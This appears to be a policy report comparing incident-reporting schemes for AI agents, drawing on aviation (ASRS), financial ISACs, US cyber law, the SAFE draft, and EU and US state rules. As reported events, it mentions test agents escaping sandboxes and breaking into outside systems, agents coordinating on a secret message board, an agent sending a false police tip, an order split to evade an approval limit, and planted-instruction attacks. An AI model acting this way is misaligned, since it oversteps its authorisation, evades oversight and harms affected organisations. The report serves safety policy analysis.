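Of the three firms in the filter order, only the payment company could join the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* restrict membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Security vendors can take part on narrower terms, and small American banks can choose to receive only critical warnings. Regulators can't use the members' channels, except for staff who need the information to protect the regulator's own systems, so a bank can describe a mistake without its supervisor seeing it. Regulators and central banks have a separate forum, where FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules* allow anonymous reports.

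Reporting is voluntary. If the payment company decides to report the diverted payment, the report goes through five steps:

1. An employee describes the fraud in FS-ISAC's sharing app or by email.
2. Software confirms that the sender is a member and extracts any indicators, meaning details that would help others recognise the same attacker, such as the thief's account number.
3. Software and analysts compare the indicators with earlier reports and commercial databases.
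4. FS-ISAC sends an alert to the relevant members. It doesn't name the payment company unless the company agrees.
5. Members that subscribe to an automated feed receive the indicators directly in their own security systems.

The feed is the fastest part of the process, but if the thief opens a new account, the members' systems will be looking for the wrong number. The more lasting lesson is that an agent might pay an account it knows only from a message. The written description contains that lesson, but somebody at another firm has to read and apply it.

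The sender also marks each report with a colour that controls who may see it.

| Mark | Who may receive the information | Would another factory hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the recipients the sender specifies | No |
| Amber | Members' staff who need it, and contractors who need it to protect a member | No |
| Green | Also peers, service providers under contract, and trusted partners in government and critical infrastructure | Probably not |
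| White | Anyone | Yes |

ISACs are organized by industry, but weaknesses in agents often affect more than one industry. Unmarked reports count as amber, so by default a warning about purchasing agents would reach banks but no manufacturers, even though manufacturers are the ones that run these agents.

Competition law also limits what members can do with a report. They may not discuss prices or business plans, and nobody may use FS-ISAC's forums to recommend that members adopt or boycott a product. If one brand of sales agent kept passing on false account numbers, FS-ISAC could describe the weakness, but each member would have to decide alone whether to keep dealing with that agent.

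FS-ISAC shares a member's information with government agencies only with the member's permission, and it withholds the member's name. It can't promise complete secrecy, because a court can order anyone who holds the information to disclose it.

### One report in the Aviation Safety Reporting System

ASRS exists because one airline learned a lesson and had no way to tell the others. On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

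The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 but soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA's explanation that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

Anyone can report, including mechanics, air traffic controllers and drone operators. Suppose a pilot descends below the assigned altitude by mistake and corrects the error before anything happens. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA would handle the pilot's report:

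1. The pilot describes the event online or on paper. A strip at the top of the form holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If they see a hazard, they can send an alert without names to whoever is able to fix it.
3. NASA groups reports of the same event and chooses which to analyse in detail. An analyst may telephone the pilot with questions.
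4. NASA returns the stamped strip to the pilot, removes other identifying details and destroys the original report.
5. The anonymous account goes into a public database.

After the fourth step, only the pilot can prove who filed the report. The pilot may need that proof if the FAA hears of the mistake from another source, such as a controller. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency can then still find that the pilot broke a rule. However, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot had no violations in the previous five years, and the pilot reported the mistake to NASA within ten days of making it or learning of it. The FAA also promises not to use the report itself as evidence.

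Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. Its examples of crimes are hijacking and drug running, so the exception rarely affects an honest pilot. The same wording would do a lot of harm in a scheme for AI agents. Planting an instruction to steal money is probably a crime, so a clerk who reported one would lose anonymity because of someone else's crime. Such a scheme would have to limit the exception to crimes the reporter committed.

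NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. Most reports are useful mainly as material for the public database, research studies and a monthly newsletter that retells incidents as lessons. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify the reports. A rise in reports about one airport could therefore mean that the airport has become more dangerous or only that more people are reporting.

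NASA can't order anyone to act on its alerts. In 2023 it sent one about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The markings met the official standard and would have passed a compliance audit, but the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

### Why a firm stays silent

A pilot can file a report quickly, and doing so may help them keep their licence. Reporting can be much riskier for a firm. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists the risks of breaking privacy or antitrust law, losing sales or share value, and helping competitors that share nothing in return.

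Let *c* be what a report costs the firm, *b* the firm's own benefit from reporting, and *v* the benefit to each of the other members. In a body with *n* members, the firm reports if

*b* > *c*

but reporting is worthwhile for the members as a group if

*b* + (*n* − 1)*v* > *c*

Suppose the payment company belongs to a body with 120 members. A report would cost it $200,000 and bring it $20,000 in useful advice, and each other member would save $5,000. The total benefit would be $20,000 + 119 × $5,000 = $615,000, about three times the cost. But the payment company would lose $180,000 by reporting, so it doesn't report. Recruiting more members would raise the total benefit without changing the company's decision.

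If the $200,000 consists of $150,000 of legal risk, $40,000 of lost business and $10,000 of staff time, legal protection removes the first part and anonymity removes the second. The body could also give members' reports only to firms that contribute their own. If each of the other members files one report a year, and each report is worth $5,000 to the payment company, the company would lose up to $595,000 a year by not reporting.

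| Arrangement | Cost to the firm | Benefit to the firm | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $200,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Anonymity only | $160,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Legal protection only | $50,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Legal protection and anonymity | $10,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Access for contributors only; 20 others report | $200,000 | $120,000 | No |
| Access for contributors only; all 119 others report | $200,000 | $615,000 | Yes |

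In this example, legal protection seems useless until the body adds anonymity. Restricting access works only if enough other firms already contribute. The payment company needs at least 37 others to report before joining is worthwhile, but only seven if it has legal protection. A new body with few reports to offer therefore benefits most from legal protection.

Restricted access has practical problems too. The body can't easily distinguish a firm that is hiding incidents from one that has had none, and a firm can submit trivial reports to keep its access. FS-ISAC uses a milder incentive. It considers how much members share when it chooses people for its regional threat committees.

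### Two economic models of sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that firms may not share even when sharing costs them nothing directly. In their model, each of two firms chooses how much to spend on security and how much of its knowledge to pass on. A firm wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, *P* × *L* + *x*, where *P* is the chance of a breach, *L* the loss and *x* the firm's own spending. In one of their examples, the chance of a breach is

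*P* = 1 / ((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1))

where *y* is the part of the other firm's spending that benefits this firm through sharing. Take a loss of 100, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Without sharing, *y* is 0 and the firm does best to spend 9. It then has a 10% chance of a breach and a total expected cost of 19. If *y* is 3, the firm spends only 4, its chance of a breach falls to 5% and its total cost falls to 9.

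Sharing always lowers a firm's total cost in the model, but it doesn't always improve security. In another example, the firm cut its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rose from 0.185% to 0.194%.

When two firms can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. If one firm shares, the other can spend less on security, which leaves less for the first firm to learn in return. This result is worse than the one in the table because anonymity and legal protection can't fix it. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the other members' losses and paying it a fixed subsidy, so that a member whose silence led to a breach elsewhere would pay for it. But the sharing body would have to know how much each member could lose and how well its security works, which seems unrealistic.

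*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more optimistic conclusion because its model includes customers. When firms share security information, their products become more secure and customers buy more of them. One firm's sharing encourages its competitor to share and to invest in security, especially in a competitive industry. The firms still share less than would be best for society. Part of their gain comes from weaker price competition, so Gal-Or and Ghose want laws that let firms coordinate on security but not on prices.

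The two models differ mainly in whether customers reward sharing. A company that sells payment agents might win business by showing that it learns from incidents. The factory probably wouldn't, because people who buy its goods don't care how it pays for air filters. Agent vendors therefore have a better reason to share than firms that only use agents, although those firms may see more of the failures.

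In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, both firms share more information if one commits first. This fits what happened in July 2026, when Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, though public pressure could also explain the timing.

Leaks can end such cooperation. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a security company that cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, in 2003. The company accused CERT of passing details of unpublished vulnerabilities to outsiders, including potential competitors. By contrast, the FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached the confidentiality of ASRS.

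### The 2015 Act and the evidence on sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US law meant to make sharing easier. It protects companies from liability when they voluntarily exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other or with the government. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists further protections, including an exemption from antitrust law and confidential treatment of business information. Sharing a document with the government also doesn't waive legal privilege, so a firm's lawyers have one less reason to keep an investigation secret.

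The Act fits some agent incidents better than others. A planted instruction and the account number it contains would probably count as threat indicators. If a purchasing agent split an order to avoid an approval limit, there would be no attacker to warn about, so a cautious lawyer might advise the factory that the Act doesn't apply.

The Act is also close to expiring. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again briefly in early 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Federal News Network's *CR extends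 cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) says that Senator Rand Paul has blocked earlier long-term renewals over concerns about free speech.

Another short extension looks more likely. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is preparing for a temporary spending law that would run to 31 March 2027. The last such law also extended the Act, and the next one could do the same. Industry groups say that the Treasury's new Gold Eagle clearinghouse, through which companies and agencies find and fix vulnerabilities, depends on the Act's protections.

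It is hard to say how much these protections matter in practice. The 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). But the lapse was short, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections, which it later did retroactively. A firm deciding whether to commit to a new sharing scheme for several years might react differently to a lapse than one that already shares every day.

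WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) notes that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. The number shared is a poor measure of success because it doesn't show how many attacks the indicators stopped.

There is also little good evidence on whether ISAC members suffer fewer breaches. In 2003 Gordon and colleagues wrote that the little available data suggested minimal sharing within ISACs, and both economic papers called for rigorous studies. Simply comparing members with other firms would have the same problem as the Cyber Essentials figures, because firms that join an ISAC probably already take security more seriously. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* may have had such doubts. They ranked incident sharing second for importance but only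 sixth for cost-effectiveness, according to Gekker and colleagues.

### What nine industries chose

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They focus on AI systems that harm people or violate their rights and leave out attacks on AI systems, so their findings apply more directly to an agent that exceeds its authority than to one that an attacker has deceived.

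Few of the reporting systems are designed both to help an industry learn from incidents and to hold firms responsible, because fear of punishment discourages the reports people would learn the most from. Industries that want both usually run separate systems.

Mandatory reports usually cover severe harm and go to a regulator. Requiring them can change how firms behave. Wei and Heim cite a study that found complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% under state laws requiring firms to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Firms also look for gaps in such rules. Some states exempted encrypted data, and firms there didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about breaches fell by 13%.

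A law on agent incidents would need similar care. If it covered only "significant" actions, a company could decide that most of its incidents weren't significant. Wei and Heim suggest that firms could send a short first report soon after discovering a severe incident and add the cause later. This would suit the filter order, where the factory could report the missing money long before anyone found the planted line.

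A regulator can force a firm to fix a problem, but firms tell it less than they would tell a neutral body. Regulators may also prefer not to collect reports that make their own work look bad. NASA avoids both problems because it neither regulates airlines nor is responsible for their safety. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and a proposed ISAC for AI companies would face a similar choice between enforcing rules and hearing about more mistakes.

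Neutrality alone doesn't attract reports. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it didn't work.

A sharing body can collect reports of near misses or only of incidents that caused harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If that ratio held for agents, a body that heard of only 1% of near misses would still receive three for every harmful incident. Reporting a near miss also carries less legal risk, since there is no victim to sue. Wei and Heim found a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished.

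The number of places to report also matters. Twenty-two US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap. For spills and accidents, by contrast, the Coast Guard runs a single contact point that passes each report to the right agency. A factory that doesn't yet know whether a thief or a malfunction caused its loss would benefit from a similar service.

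### Where the aviation comparison is weak

The FAA's offer of immunity works because the FAA can take away a pilot's licence. An employee who supervises an AI purchasing agent has no such licence, so a promise not to suspend one would give them no protection. The employee is more likely to worry about being fired, and the firm about being sued. The FAA's waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so a scheme for AI agents would have to protect both the employee and the firm in other ways.

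Pilots also tend to know when they have made a mistake. A crew that narrowly misses a mountain knows it without checking a log. When an agent nearly pays a thief, there may be no human witness, and the agent can't report a deception it hasn't noticed. A reporting scheme for agents would therefore depend much more on monitoring software and on people who search the traces.

Aviation has relatively few organisations that can fix a given problem. A handful of manufacturers build most large airliners, and each airport controls its own markings, so NASA usually knows where to send an alert. AI is similar in that a few companies develop the leading models. But each firm that uses agents chooses their tools and permissions, so a warning about carelessly set permissions could concern thousands of firms. Wei and Heim add that competition makes AI developers reluctant to share technical details that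 others would need in order to learn from an incident.

Aircraft also change slowly. An airline may fly the same type for decades, so a ten-year-old report on a confusing cockpit display can still be useful. A report on how one model followed a planted instruction may be out of date within months, though a lesson about permissions should last longer. AI failures can also spread faster. The TWA crash came six weeks after the near miss at Dulles, which left enough time for a warning. NASA allows five working days for a first reading, which would be too slow for an instruction that agents copy to each other within an hour.

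Finally, ASRS is backed by a regulator, the FAA, which funds the system, grants the immunity and can turn a lesson into a rule for every airline. In 1981, reports to ASRS contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its work has prevented, but it can point to changes that airlines had to make. No US agency has comparable authority over the firms that build and use AI agents. If a neutral body found a dangerous default setting in a popular agent program, it could warn the developers and publish the warning, but it would have no regulator to turn to if they didn't change the setting.

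## Incident reporting schemes for AI agents

No single body collects reports of AI agents' failures the way NASA collects reports of pilots' mistakes. Companies and governments have begun to set up or propose reporting channels, and some laws now require developers to report the worst incidents. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal that fits agents most closely. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published it as a draft on 4 August 2026, eight days after Nvidia launched the alliance to develop open security tools for AI.

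### What SAFE would ask of its members

Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). They want members from the whole supply chain: model developers, firms that deploy agents, their business customers, independent researchers, critical infrastructure operators, and providers of tools, cloud services and tests. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

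Members would agree to report an event in which an AI system

- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation,
- breaches confidential information, or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

SAFE members would also report some near misses. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a member could report an event before it knew whether an attacker was involved. The federal definition of a control incident makes such early reporting difficult.

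Members would also have to preserve evidence. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, agent traces, tool calls, settings, model versions, credentials, human approvals and a full timeline. That is most of what an investigator would need for the filter order. The deadlines below come from Axios, except the one for customers, which Cybersecurity Dive reported.

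| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers whose data has credibly been exposed |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes the preliminary facts, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

SAFE would compare the reports, look for recurring failures and publish remedies, such as tests for other firms to run, detection rules and recommended settings. Some of this is meant to address the failures at Irregular, the contractor whose tests let Claude and Gemini onto the internet. Each review would cover whether an outside evaluator or cloud provider had undermined a control the firm relied on. Possible recommendations include blocking all outgoing connections by default and having someone independent check the isolation.

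SAFE is still a proposal. In early September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments, and there is no public sign that it has started taking reports since. Other alliance work has moved faster. On 1 December Nvidia released tools it had built with Microsoft and other alliance members for assessing the risks of AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

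### The draft rules and the incidents of 2026

SAFE's deadlines would have made the most difference in the Australian case. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August and emailed the agency on 10 September. If the deadlines run from discovery, a SAFE member would have had to send the exchange a confidential report by 17 August, and the agency should have heard even sooner. The deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

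Google had not disclosed Gemini's break-ins earlier because the model stopped once it recognised that its targets were real. Under the draft's rule about intent, believing that an environment is simulated may explain an incident but doesn't remove the duty to report it. Google knew of the break-ins by late July, so its preliminary public report would have been due in late August, about three weeks before it confirmed them.

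The most valuable report would have been about the message board that an OpenAI team found its test agents using around 26 May. If filed four business days later, it would have reached SAFE 40 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI probably wouldn't have filed it, though, because a company can't report a near miss until someone with the authority to report it recognises it.

Requiring companies to hand over evidence might help uncover missed incidents, because it gives them a reason to review their records again. Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs in July relied on an AI agent and missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside research group, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

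Other events would probably fall outside the draft. Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a form that anyone could use, so it didn't enter a system without authorisation. PocketOS lost its own database, not someone else's. AISI's test agents took unauthorised action against outsiders, but AISI is a government body, and it is unclear whether an observer would have the same duty to report as a member.

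The draft would miss the filter order too, because no agent broke into or leaked anything. The three triggers fit the summer's break-ins well, but in groups of agents the damage often comes from authorised steps that together produce a result nobody approved. A fourth trigger could cover any event in which agents moved money, data or permissions in a way the responsible person had not approved.

### Confidential reports without a safe harbour

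SAFE's supporters compare it to ASRS, NASA's reporting system for aviation. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent, which can observe everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder, and that security experts should be able to study the recordings after an accident.

This mixes two aviation systems. ASRS collects pilots' own accounts of mistakes, while flight recorders are used in accident investigations, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts in the US. The NTSB can demand evidence, but SAFE would have to rely on its members to provide the same kind of evidence, without offering them the protections that ASRS gives pilots.

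TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". It argues that someone suing a firm can demand in court the records it keeps for SAFE. This is true, but the firm isn't much safer without SAFE. A court can usually order it to produce any logs it has, and it can be penalized for deleting them once it expects a lawsuit. SAFE adds risk mainly through logs that the firm would otherwise have deleted on schedule and through the firm's own written explanation of what it did wrong.

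Other firms would learn from the written explanation, so it is the part most worth protecting. In transport, US law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts remain available. Congress could protect SAFE's analyses in the same way without shielding careless firms from claims based on the facts. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act might not protect these analyses when an agent misbehaves without an attacker's involvement.

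A second deterrent to reporting is that SAFE's members would have to publish their preliminary reports within 30 days, presumably under their own names. Neither anonymity nor legal protection alone was enough for the payment company in the earlier example, and under the draft it would keep neither for long. Cybersecurity Dive notes that publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious company could use that exception to avoid publishing almost every time.

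In August, Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Companies gave nothing up by agreeing at that point. Their willingness will be tested more when a member has a serious incident that nobody else knows about and its lawyers ask what it gains by reporting.

### The companies that stayed out

The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Mistral and Dell, but in October 2026 its website still didn't list Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Models from these four companies caused most of the testing incidents that became public in 2026. The draft would apply equally to open and proprietary models, so its rules don't explain why these developers are absent.

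The alliance also campaigns for open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to join because he was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons, and called instead for mandatory safety tests of all models, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*. A laboratory can hold that view and still want to learn from other companies' incidents. SAFE would be easier for such a laboratory to join if it were separate from an organisation that takes a side on open models.

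OpenAI said in September that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. The company said it was developing its own framework. If each laboratory writes its own rules for what to report, someone will have to reconcile the reports before comparing them.

Nvidia's role raises a question about neutrality. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over the alliance on 2 September, and the draft says that no single vendor should control SAFE's findings. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that Nvidia is expected to buy Hugging Face for 12.93 billion dollars, which would put two of the draft's five named contributors under one owner. Nvidia also develops its own models and sells chips to companies that would submit confidential reports. Even with a neutral host for the alliance,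 those companies will want to know who can open their reports.

A journalist at a conference in Prague asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether members would share information with their rivals. Weatherford answered that success depended on the participants and that some would always ask whether sharing was best for their company. He also said that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval to join. But a larger membership doesn't give any one firm a stronger reason to report, as the payment company's case showed.

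### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading laboratories already have a private channel for sharing safety information, under a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies taking part.

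The Forum's members share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around safeguards; threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act on its own. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum also set up legal safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, and SAFE would need them too.

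The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check. The incidents at Irregular are a partial test of the agreement. Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to it when their models got onto the internet during Irregular's tests, but it didn't prevent the repeats because the companies hadn't noticed the first cases. According to public accounts, Irregular then told the companies about the problem, but it is unclear from these accounts whether the companies also used the Forum's channel.

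The agreement has no deadlines and no list of events that members must report. The Forum defends this by distinguishing information sharing, which is continuous and voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a defined event triggers a formal notice to an authority. It prefers near misses to be shared voluntarily, because a broad duty to report them could make serious cases harder to spot and lead companies to disclose less. It also warns against deadlines that assume an investigator has already found the root cause.

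SAFE combines the two functions, so this criticism partly applies to it. Its four-day report should be workable if members can leave the cause blank, as Wei and Heim recommend for first reports. A harder problem is that a report to SAFE would record the date a company knew about an incident. If a law also required a report within 15 days, a regulator could use that date to show the company was late. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger legal duties.

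The Forum includes the leading developers but no evaluators, tool makers or ordinary users of agents, while SAFE invites all three groups but lacks most of the leading developers. Microsoft belongs to both, but the Forum's limits on using shared information probably prevent it from passing that information to SAFE. The Forum wants to expand to other frontier AI companies and possibly to governments, but this would still exclude the factory.

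### MITRE, public databases and flaw reports

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 with companies from several industries. Anyone can send in a report. The initiative removes identifying details from reports before sharing them with participants, who can use them to update ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The filter order would fit well here, since planting instructions in documents is one of the techniques in the catalogue, but a group of agents that failed without any attacker would fit less well.

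The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs, collects news reports and submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor automatically gathers news stories about AI incidents. Both databases are public and free, and they cover many industries. But journalists rarely have the agent traces, so an entry may record that a company's agent deleted a database without explaining which permission allowed it. Failures that go unpublicized, such as a diverted invoice payment that the firm writes off, may never appear.

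Researchers have also built a tool for reporting flaws before they cause an incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes FLARE-AI, which 49 experts from 32 organisations helped develop. People usually report a flaw to one company even when it affects many, a problem that common-cause failures make worse. FLARE-AI is meant to send one report to everyone concerned, but it is at the demonstration stage and delivers reports to only a few organisations.

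### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with NIST's AI centre and the national cyber director. The plan gave no launch date, and the AI-ISAC remains a proposal. Its founders would have to decide whether these threats include an agent that breaks its limits without an attacker's involvement.

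Gold Eagle is further along but has a different purpose. The White House launched it in July 2026 to create a clearinghouse that receives reports of software flaws and speeds up repairs. It involves CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies. AI models have become very good at finding such flaws, and the volunteers and companies that maintain the software can't keep up. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026).

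A software flaw usually has an owner, a version number and eventually a patch. The OpenClaw setting that lets agents write to memory without screening is such a flaw, because the developers can change it for everyone. But the purchasing agent's trust in a signed message results from a model, a firm's instructions and its approval process working together, so no single update would fix it at every firm. Gold Eagle could therefore reduce the number of ways to break into agent software while receiving no reports of most failures in groups of agents.

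### Reporting duties in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if it has disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

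The EU has deferred its requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 has little to apply to until then. Even afterwards it won't cover the filter order, because buying supplies isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The article also does not fit groups of agents well. A provider must report when it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its own system and the harm. For example, a hospital's booking agent, an insurer's agent and a laboratory's agent, each from a different provider, might together delay an urgent treatment. Each provider can see that its own agent followed its instructions, and may honestly conclude that something else caused the delay. The hospital could see the harm, but it may not have traces from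 the other two agents.

The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's code of practice sets out how to comply. Companies that sign the code commit to sending the EU's AI Office a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is 5 days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code. Meta refused, but must still report serious incidents under the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

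Even this duty might not have covered the intrusion into Hugging Face. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, so a law that applies only once a model is released can miss the period when developers most need to learn from each other.

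### California, New York and Australia

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and a large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million.

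The threshold for a critical safety incident is high. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe. Of the 2026 incidents, the agents' secret message board at OpenAI comes closest to the fourth kind, but it is debatable whether it qualifies. The false tip in Philadelphia and the Medicare breach fall well below the threshold.

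New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its amended text closely follows California's law, so it should bring faster reports of much the same rare events. Neither law requires a firm that only uses agents to report anything.

Australia is considering a reporting duty that matches past incidents much more closely. After the Medicare breach, its government said it wanted AI companies to report rogue-agent incidents to the organisation affected and to the Australian Signals Directorate. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that the government hopes to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026. If the law's definition of "rogue" excludes agents that an attacker has deceived, it will have the same gap as the US definition of a control incident.

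### The schemes compared

| Scheme and status | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Confidentiality | Legal protection | Incidents in groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft) | Members to SAFE and those affected | Unauthorised access, breach of confidential data, continued probing, some near misses | At once; 72 hours; 4 business days; 30 and 90 days | First report confidential, later facts public | None | Only if one of the triggers applies |
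| Frontier Model Forum (active) | Six AI companies to each other | Weaknesses, threats, dangerous capabilities | None | Limits on use | Agreed terms; no immunity | Not a separate category |
| MITRE (open) | Anyone to MITRE | Incidents involving AI systems, mainly attacks | None | Identifying details removed | None of its own | Possible if an attacker is involved |
| Public databases (open) | Anyone; news reports | Harm or near harm | None | Public | None | Rarely enough detail |
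| AI-ISAC (proposed) | Critical infrastructure firms to each other and government | AI security threats | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Gold Eagle (launched) | People who find software flaws to a federal clearinghouse | Software vulnerabilities | None for incidents | Partly depends on the 2015 Act | Partly depends on the 2015 Act | Only flaws in agent software |
| EU Article 73 (high-risk rules deferred) | Providers to national authorities | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authorities must protect business secrets | None | Each provider judges its own system |
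| EU code (in force) | Signatories to the AI Office | Serious harm linked to a leading model | 2 to 15 days | Same as Article 73 | None | Each developer judges its own model |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Large-model developers to the state | Deaths, catastrophes, dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours | Exempt from public records law | None | Not a separate category |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers to the state | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Similar to California's | None | Not a separate category |
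| Australian proposal | AI companies to those affected and the Signals Directorate | Rogue-agent incidents | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set |

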